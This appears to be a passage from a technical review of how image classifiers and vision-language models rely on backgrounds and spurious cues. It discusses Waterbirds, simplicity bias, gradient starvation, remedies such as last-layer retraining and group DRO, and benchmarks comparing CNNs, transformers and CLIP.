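People use context too, so a network that imitated them perfectly would still rely on backgrounds. On Davenport and Potter's pictures, it would lose about 14 points when the scene didn't fit the object. If VGG-16's 27-point loss is a fair estimate for a standard network, perfect imitation would roughly halve the loss. Xiao and colleagues removed the gap entirely on their own test by training on random backgrounds. Rajesh and colleagues count a positive incongruence index as a brain-like property, so by their standard a network with no gap is less like a person.

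The outcome also depends on which human behaviour the network imitates. The 14 points were measured after only a glimpse of each image, and Seijdel and colleagues note that the background matters less to people when no mask cuts their viewing short. Click maps record what people choose as important. People may choose less of the scene than actually influences them, so training on click maps could in principle push background reliance below the human level. Training on similarity judgements could have the opposite effect if people group things by where they occur. When Bracci and colleagues asked people to arrange pictures by how often they see them together, people put each animal near its habitat, and the final layers of ordinary ImageNet networks already had a similar arrangement.

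## Waterbirds: why training settles on the background

Bracci and colleagues controlled which scene each object appeared in, so they could measure how a network picked up the pairing. Waterbirds, a widely used data set, applies the same idea to a task with only two labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

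In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, and the test set instead divide each kind equally between land and water. *SAGE* (2026) lists the counts:

| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
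| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

### A rule that ignores the bird

Of every 1,000 training images, about 730 show landbirds on land, 220 waterbirds on water, 40 landbirds on water and 10 waterbirds on land. A rule that answers "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every land scene gets 730 + 220 = 950 of them right, or 95%. Its accuracy is 100% on the two groups where bird and background match and 0% on the other two.

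Worst-group accuracy makes this failure visible. It is the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy}(g)$$

The background rule scores 0% on this measure. A rule that relied on the bird and was right 90% of the time in every group would score 90%, but its average training accuracy would be five points lower than the background rule's.

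Average accuracy can hide reliance on the background even on the test set. Half of the test images are mismatched, so the background rule is right on only half of them. But Sagawa and colleagues, and many later papers, report an average that weights the four groups by their shares of the training set, which brings the rule's accuracy back to 95%.

### Why training reaches the background first

The order in which networks learn things explains more of their reliance on the background than the training objective alone does. The objective favours recognising the birds, since a network that recognised every bird would have a lower average error than one that used the background rule.

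Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. With two classes and the usual logarithmic penalty, the strength of each image's influence on the score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An image that the network already labels correctly with 99% confidence therefore has almost no influence.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, one that indicates the bird perfectly and one that indicates the background. Both weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for every image, and each image pushes on each weight with a strength of 0.5. All 1,000 images push the bird weight up, for a total of 500. For the background weight, 950 images push up and 50 push down, for a net push of 475 − 25 = 450.

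If the network learns only the background until that weight settles, it will be 95% confident in the class that matches the background. The matched images then push with a strength of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the mismatched ones with 50 × 0.95 = 47.5. These pushes cancel out for the background weight but add up to 95 for the bird weight.

| Stage | Push on background weight | Push on bird weight |
|---|---|---|
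| Start of training | 450 | 500 |
| Background learned | 0 | 95 |
| Background learned, no mismatched images in training | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Once a network learns the background, the pressure to learn the bird falls by about four fifths. Half of the remaining pressure comes from 50 images, which a large network can memorise.

The first row shows that being predictive is not enough to put the background first, because the bird starts with the larger push. The background also has to be easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature is learned faster at the start if

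$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

Here the two β's are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the background only has to be about 11% stronger than the bird. A colour or texture that fills most of the frame may well be that much stronger.

Researchers call the preference for easy features simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case, in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Networks of several designs used only the simplest feature, although they could learn the harder ones.

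The results on Waterbirds fit this order of learning. After one pass through the training images, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the background rule's 95% and 0%. After 300 passes, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. By then the network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it still mislabelled 40% of new images in its worst group.

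### Gradient starvation and margins

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. (The gradient is the direction and size of the push on the weights.) *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave it a precise definition. If *s*₁ is the strength of one feature and *z*₂* is the trained network's response to another, the first starves the second when

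$$\frac{d z_2^{*}}{d (s_1^{2})} < 0$$

Strengthening the first feature weakens the network's final response to the second. The paper proves this for cases where the first feature is stronger and the same training examples contain both. The proof covers two classes and two features, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

Starvation can also leave a network with small margins, so that the boundary between its two answers runs close to the training examples. The same paper shows this with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, a straight boundary could only just separate the classes, and the network learned that boundary without using the points' vertical position. After a slight shift made a straight boundary impossible, the network learned a curved one that used both directions. In the first version, a penalty on large output scores also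 produced a curved boundary, while longer training, a different optimiser and common forms of regularisation did not. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so training continues to strengthen the others.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) removed the assumption of near-linearity. In their toy problem, the true label depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither input reveals it alone, while a third input usually matches the label. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. The network's large margins on the majority of examples then slow all further learning. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and to 0% where it doesn't, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the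 true rule without the shortcut.

This theorem requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a constant share, as in Waterbirds, which suggests that the network does eventually learn the true rule while keeping the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains why more data might help. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. "Go by the background" is a short rule, but the description must also list its exceptions, and that list grows with the data. A rule with 50 exceptions in 1,000 images would have 5,000 in 100,000. With enough data, switching to a longer rule about birds makes the total description shorter. Networks followed this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark, though Xiao and colleagues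 found that more ImageNet photographs barely changed the background gap.

Simplicity bias sometimes favours the right feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. Muon, an optimiser that makes networks learn features more evenly, did better than standard gradient descent when the pixel was bright, but worse when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature.

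### The bird is still encoded

If starvation were complete, a network trained on Waterbirds would know little about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of the data set with different shares of matching backgrounds, and measured worst-group accuracy:

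| Training images | Tested on normal images (%) | Tested on grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had therefore learned the information it needed, but the background overrode that information when present.

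The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not learn that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on normal images, about the same as the standard network. Unfamiliar clutter can evidently reduce accuracy as much as a misleading cue, so low worst-group accuracy alone does not prove that a network learned the link between background and label.

These results rule out complete starvation in Waterbirds, but they are a weak test of starvation in general. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they did not have to learn bird features from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed an easy digit that matched the label in most or all images, and the bottom half showed something harder that always matched it, such as a car or a truck.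 When the digit matched in 95% or 99% of images, a simple classifier could recover the harder feature from the network's last internal layer with high accuracy. When the digit always matched, the networks got every image wrong in their worst group. The simple classifier could still recover the harder feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it was much less accurate for cars and trucks.

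So a network may fail to learn the harder feature when the shortcut is perfect and much easier. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) similarly describes networks that "forget" other features once the simple ones classify the whole training set. When 5% of the training images are exceptions to the shortcut, as in standard Waterbirds, the network learns the bird feature but gives it too little weight.

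### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. Suppose a network gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1 for "waterbird", and the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the same features would give a score of 1.5 and the correct class. Real networks behave somewhat like this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a Waterbirds image is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone.

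Their remedy keeps the other layers and trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from the four groups. They took this set from the validation images, where the smallest groups have 133 images each, so it can hold at most 4 × 133 = 532. They repeated the training on ten random selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted towards the matched groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

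They also applied the method to ImageNet-9, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on images of objects with random backgrounds. This improved accuracy on such images, and adding unedited photographs to the retraining set kept the drop in accuracy on ordinary images small.

The method depends on the balanced set. The validation images include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set does, so part of the gain comes from better data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

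### Why the starting figures differ

Papers disagree about how badly standard training does on Waterbirds, even when they all use a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights:

| Source | Training set-up | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One pass through the data | 6.7 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 passes, usual penalty | 60.0 |
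| Sagawa and colleagues | Settings with the best worst-group validation accuracy | 63.7 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Starting point for last-layer retraining | 74.9 |

Average accuracy in the same experiments stays between 93.8% and 98.1%, so someone who tunes for the average could end up with almost any of these networks. Tuning for the worst group requires validation images labeled by group, and not every version of the data set has enough of them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a split whose skewed validation set contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so one more correct answer raises that group's accuracy by almost 8 points. The choice of architecture also adds variation.

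A remedy's gain is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline from the same paper. Last-layer retraining scores 18 points above Kirichenko and colleagues' baseline, but the gain would appear to be 29 points if the result were compared with Sagawa and colleagues' tuned baseline.

### Balancing the groups

If the trouble is that mismatched images are rare, the obvious remedy is to make them count for more. Sagawa and colleagues tried this in two ways. The simpler one draws training images from each of the four groups equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%. The other, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average error with the error of whichever group is currently worst:

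$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \text{average loss of } f \text{ on group } g$$

Group DRO reached 91.4%, but only with strong regularisation, meaning a large penalty on the weights or early stopping. With the usual penalty and 300 passes through the training data, it scored 76.9%. A large network can fit every training image, and after that no group has any training error left for the method to emphasise.

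Discarding images also works surprisingly well. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison includes standard training on a random subset with groups of equal size. The smallest group has 56 images, so the subset has only 224, less than 5% of the training set, yet the result was 89.1%.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which images are chosen as well as on the group proportions. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways of selecting a subset of the training images. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Random selection with the same group proportions as the paper's own method gave 63.7%, which was still lower than that method's result. With those proportions fixed, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

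Group labels take work to collect, so other methods try to identify the mismatched images without them. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the images the first got wrong. It scored 86.7% in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) also weights the errors by how uncertain the first network was. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) trains two networks side by side and pushes the second one's saliency map towards the opposite of the first's. Mitchell and colleagues assume that the first network learns the shortcut rather than the bird, and they still used group labels to choose the settings.

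### When every background matches

Without any mismatched training images, the labels are ambiguous. "Waterbird" could mean a kind of bird or a picture of water, and both readings fit the data perfectly. Reweighting the images cannot settle which is meant, so the missing information has to come from something other than these images and labels.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, ran several methods on Waterbirds with and without the 240 mismatched training images:

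| Method | Worst-group accuracy with mismatched images (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Earlier augmentation method using full bird outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Last-layer retraining and group DRO lost their advantage and did worse than standard training. Group DRO's 82.2% in the easier setting is 9 points below Sagawa and colleagues' figure. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using group information.

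Their own method creates the missing images. A small network learns to separate bird from background using 287 images with labelled patches. The method then cuts out every training bird, fills the holes in the backgrounds and pastes birds onto random scenes. When the original training data had no mismatched images, this beat the best of the other methods by 13.1 points. The patch labels are similar to the regions that people mark for attribution alignment, but this method uses them to edit the images and doesn't use saliency maps.

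A small set of edited images can reduce a classifier's reliance on the background. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, made 124 pairs of images that show the same bird on land and on water. Each training step first adjusts the network so that each feature contributes the same amount to its answer for both images in a pair, then adjusts it again using the usual labels. If the network still gives different answers for too many pairs, the method shrinks the second adjustment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3%, while the best saliency-guided method they compared reached 56.7%. Accuracy was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208, so most of the benefit comes from the first 40.

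In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) remove the background from the features of CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, before training a classifier on them. They paste one bird onto many random scenes and average the encoder's outputs, which largely cancels what differs between the scenes and keeps what comes from the bird. Then they train the encoder to produce that average for the bird in any scene. An ordinary classifier that used the new encoder's features and was trained only on matched images reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 24.5% for the original encoder.

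Much of this gain came from training on birds pasted onto random backgrounds. A control trained on the same pasted images with ordinary labels reached 71.4%. The pasted images also came from the same two photo collections as Waterbirds, which makes the test easier. On natural photographs of similar-looking birds, the method still improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoder. The method needs cut-out birds, but the cut-outs can be rough. It scored 82.5% with rectangular boxes instead of outlines.

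Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, describe backgrounds in words instead of using masks or edited pictures. They asked a language model for features that often mislead image classifiers and added phrases for these, such as "in the mountains", to the captions used to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet. They also added a penalty to keep the model's responses to the altered captions close to those of the original CLIP, so that fine-tuning would not strengthen its use of backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 14.3 points, although the model was not trained on Waterbirds images.

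## Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Most of the Waterbirds results come from one convolutional network, the ResNet-50. A vision transformer might use backgrounds differently because it shares information between image patches from the first layer on. This could mix the scene into the object's representation early, or help the network pick out the object. Two studies compared many models of both designs. One added noise to either the object or the background, and the other pasted objects onto increasingly unsuitable backgrounds.

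### Noise on the object, noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the objects, so the researchers could add random noise to only the object or only the background. They measured a model's sensitivity to each region by how much accuracy it lost when noise covered that region. They tested about 5,000 images at seven noise strengths, with ten random draws at each strength.

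The models had learned different tasks, so the researchers kept each network's layers fixed and trained a new last layer for the ten classes. Every model then scored above 90% on clean images.

The raw difference between the two accuracies would be a poor basis for comparison, because a model that copes well with noise anywhere has little room for a difference. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) corrects for this:

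$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

Here *a*<sub>bg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the background, *a*<sub>fg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the object, and *ā* is their average. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average. For example, a model might score 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. Its average is 70%, which allows a difference of at most 60 points (100% and 40%), so its RFS is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A more noise-robust model that scores 95% and 85% has a difference of 10 points, but its average of 90% allows at most 20, so its RFS is 0.5. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background reduces accuracy more than noise on the object does.

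The ResNets' relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) stayed about the same at every noise level. Transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets when the noise was weak, but the transformers' RFS rose as the noise got stronger. So neither design consistently relied more on the object.

Models of the same design differed greatly in RFS depending on how they were trained. ViT and DeiT are both transformers, but the DeiTs had a much lower RFS. The ViTs had trained on a larger version of ImageNet, while the DeiTs had used only the standard one and compensated with heavily altered copies of its images. Contrastive training, which pulls the representations of matching inputs together and pushes others apart, also lowered RFS in both ResNets and transformers. SimCLR matches two altered versions of the same picture, and CLIP matches pictures with their captions.

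RFS also varied by class. Ships and birds had a low RFS in several kinds of models, and adding noise to the background often lowered a model's confidence in "ship" more than adding noise to the ship itself.

Noise can also harm a model that never used the background, because the picture looks strange. RFS therefore measures how easily changes to the background disturb a model, which is broader than how much the model uses the background as evidence for the label. Larger regions also receive more noise in total, which could have affected the results, but the pattern barely changed when the researchers equalised the total.

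### Adversarial training and sensible-looking gradients

ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS. This method slightly changes each training image in whatever way most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. It is meant to protect the network from attackers who make such changes on purpose. Many researchers had blamed vulnerability to these attacks on spurious features, so they would have expected adversarial training to reduce background reliance.

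Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer an explanation. They analysed a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, some of which determine the answer while others only correlate with it. With weights *θ* and an attacker who can make changes of total size *ε*, the adversarial error is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = c_2 E + \left(c_1\sqrt{E} + \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

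*E* is the ordinary average squared error, and the constants are *c*₁ ≈ 0.80 and *c*₂ ≈ 0.36. With no attacker, *ε* is zero and the formula reduces to *E*. Otherwise it adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and the measure of size depends on the limit the attacker faces.

When the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 attack), the size of the weights is also measured as a Euclidean length. If an object feature and a background feature almost always have the same value, a weight of 1 on the object gives nearly the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. The first option has length 1 and the second has length √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. Using the background lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat when the two features disagree, but it forces the attacker to spread the changes over both, and this benefit grows with the attacker's strength.

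If the limit instead applies to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ attack), the attacker can change both features by the full amount, and the size of the weights is measured by their sum. That sum is 1 for both options, so using the background helps only if the background feature has larger values. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third is enough.

Tests on 20 adversarially trained ResNets mostly agree with this analysis. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger background gap than ordinary ResNets, compared with five of the ten ℓ∞ models. Adversarial training also lowers overall accuracy, so the relative loss is more informative. One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when matching backgrounds were replaced with random ones, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy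 than ordinary ResNets when bird and background did not match.

The researchers also used two test sets without pasted objects. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar damage to whole images, which leaves the link between object and background intact. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the adversarially trained models did about as well as ordinary ones on ImageNet-C but worse on ObjectNet. This is consistent with greater reliance on backgrounds, though unusual angles could also have contributed.

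This matters for saliency maps because the simplest ones show gradients, which measure how much the class score would change with a small change to each pixel. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi note that earlier work found adversarial training produces gradients that look sensible to people. Someone who chose a network for its convincing gradients could therefore get one that relies more on the background.

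Moayeri and colleagues compared saliency maps with measured sensitivity on RIVAL10. They computed the maps with Grad-CAM, a common method, and measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the outlined object. The average overlap was similar across models whose RFS differed widely. The adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap despite having the lowest RFS, while ViTs tended to have lower overlap even though noise tests found them sensitive to the object in every class examined. Other ways of scoring the maps ranked the models differently, and none reproduced the noise results.

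The saliency maps were more useful for finding individual cues. When the researchers sorted photographs by how little of the saliency fell on the object, they found ships with the water highlighted and birds with twigs and feeders highlighted.

### Backgrounds that fit less and less

Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark with 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes. They removed the original objects from the backgrounds with an editing tool and checked each result by eye. For each background, the benchmark ranks every class by its distance from the original object.

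To calculate the distance, they used the last layers of ten trained classifiers. That layer holds one list of weights per class, and classes that a network treats as similar have lists that point in similar directions. For classes *i* and *j* with lists *u*<sub>i</sub> and *u*<sub>j</sub>, the distance in one network is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The researchers put the ten networks' distances on a common scale and averaged them. For a background that originally contained a hen, other birds come early in the ranking.

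The researchers pasted objects from all 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave about 954,000 images. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points from the closest 25 classes to the farthest 25, with falls of 9 to 19 points depending on the model. CLIP's accuracy also fell. Adjusting for the size and position of objects and for the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cut-outs reduced the average fall to 9.9 points, so about a third of the raw effect depended on these differences.

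Models from families that were not used to define the distance still lost 13.3 points on average, which suggests that the decline is not just a result of using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers on it. The decline also appeared when the researchers built the distance from three networks pretrained without labels, with only the last layer trained on ImageNet classes.

The smooth decline did not hold for every measure of similarity. With distances from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again. The decline therefore applies to classes that are far apart by the classifier-based distance, and these may not be the classes people would call unrelated. Nobody has yet compared that distance with human judgements.

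The decline is also an average over 260 backgrounds, and on 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. Natural scenes mostly made distant objects harder to recognise, while rooms, roads and other human settings were more likely to make them easier to recognise. The researchers could not explain this difference.

With no object in the picture, six representative models still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Among all 35 models, the best had the right class in its top five guesses for about 40% of the pictures. The highest scores came from BEiT, a family of transformers, and ConvNeXt, a family of modern CNNs, so models of both designs can use scenery. About a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the missing one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

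### When patches find the object but the answer is wrong

A network that gives a wrong answer on an unsuitable background may never have detected the object, or it may have detected the object and then given more weight to something else. To distinguish these cases in a ViT, Bersch and colleagues applied its final classifier to each of the 196 patches separately after each layer, which gives every patch a label at every layer.

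In some errors, called "found but lost", many patches carried the object's label while the class token, which determines the answer, indicated another class. Until the second-to-last layer, both moved towards the object's class. In the last layer, the evidence for that class in the patches kept growing, but the class token moved away from it, and a score for the token's closeness to the correct class fell from about 48% to 23%. The correct class usually ranked second and was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases.

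Such cases explain little of the decline with distance, because their number changed only modestly. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, the object was recognised in few patches.

The researchers then tested whether the lost answers could be recovered. Their rule swaps the top two answers if their scores are close, the patches supporting the runner-up form a tighter cluster, and the two classes are not too similar. It corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. With some other corrections, it raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

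The researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same 75,000 images they used to measure that gain, so it would probably be smaller on new images. The unchanged rule also raised accuracy in four other transformers. One of these averages its patches instead of using a class token, so the problem isn't unique to class tokens.

Another approach would be to find and remove the parts of a transformer that recognise the scene. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, show why this is difficult. A transformer's final representation *z* is a sum of contributions from its parts:

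$$z = c_{\text{init}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

The parts are attention heads, which move information between patches, and small networks that process each patch. In a DeiT, the researchers separated 65 of their contributions and gathered the rest in *c*<sub>init</sub>. They translated each of the 65 into the representation used by CLIP to compare it with words, and scored how much it contributed to features such as location. The sum of three contributions was often enough to retrieve photographs of forests or beaches, and many different sets of three worked. In larger transformers, single parts responded weakly to every feature and encoded features only in combination. Information about the scene is therefore spread across the network. The scores can still help choose which parts to remove, and Balasubramanian and colleagues use them to reduce reliance on spurious cues.

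### Learning from captions instead of labels

CLIP does much better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on many altered versions of ImageNet, which led some researchers to think that learning from captions makes a model rely less on spurious cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, object that those tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they built a test called CounterAnimal that targets CLIP's.

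The dataset contains 13,100 unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The backgrounds were labelled by hand. It includes only animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy forms the easy set and the one with the lowest forms the hard set. For polar bears, these were snow (97.6%) and grass (70.9%). Because the photographs are unedited, flaws from pasting animals onto new backgrounds can't affect the results.

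| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
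| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these background cues than CLIP models. The fairest comparison is between models that do equally well on the easy photographs. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on those, but the CLIP model loses 5 percentage points more on the hard ones. Larger CLIP models have smaller drops. More training data does not reliably reduce the drop, but better-filtered data does.

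Part of CLIP's disadvantage comes from how the test was made. Its photographs were selected because they were hard for a CLIP model, and that model has the largest drop in accuracy. The ImageNet models were also trained on exactly these labels, while CLIP classified the photographs using only the label names.

It is also uncertain how much of the drop comes from backgrounds, because unedited photographs differ in other ways. Flamingos in the sky, for example, have a different pose from flamingos in water. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for two CLIP models the drop was still about 10 and 6 points with a method designed to classify the object separately from its background. If the method works as intended, background cues don't cause all of the drop in those models.

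Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reach a similar conclusion with a saliency map. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, hides each group from CLIP in turn, and measures how much the match between the picture and the label weakens. They then checked whether the most important regions lay on the animal or the background. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point rise in the error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

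That calculation probably understates the effect of the background. The map shows which regions support the wrong label, and when a jaguar is misclassified as a cheetah, most of that support will come from the cat itself. The grass behind it could still have made the model choose "cheetah" over "jaguar", but detecting this requires a test that changes the grass.

In a similar test, Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of scene, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The comparison was with unedited photographs, so the average drop includes any accuracy lost because of the editing itself.

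Other evidence is more favourable to CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well models distinguish pictures of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. The cues included 50 already known from ImageNet and others found in CLIP itself. How robust a kind of model looks therefore depends partly on which models' weaknesses the test was built around.

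### Models that answer questions

Multimodal language models pass an image through a vision encoder, often one trained like CLIP, and a language model then produces the answer. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this design removes the dependence on context. For each object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear alongside it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. The researchers asked five models whether the object was present and compared their answers for photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking.

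The next table shows results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. "Recognised" is how often a model marks an object as present when it is there, and "imagined" is how often it does so when the object is absent.

| Model | Recognised, cue present (%) | Recognised, cue absent (%) | Imagined, cue present (%) | Imagined, cue absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
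| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Recognition fell by 10 to 20 points without the cue, and all five models reported objects that weren't there several times more often when the cue was present. The models are small and most are from 2024, but Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. Its recognition gap was smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO and larger on two sets of ImageNet images.

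The figures describe strong cues rather than typical ones, because the researchers tested up to 32 suggested cues for each object and kept only the one with the largest gap. The gaps were larger than a random baseline would produce. But the photographs at the two ends of a ranking contain different objects in different sizes and positions, and these differences may cause some of the gap.

Hosseini and colleagues told the models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, but this did not remove the recognition gap. On one set of pictures, Llama's gap shrank slightly, from 10.4 to 8.6 points, while Qwen2-VL's grew from 6.2 to 8.2. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt didn't remove the gap either.

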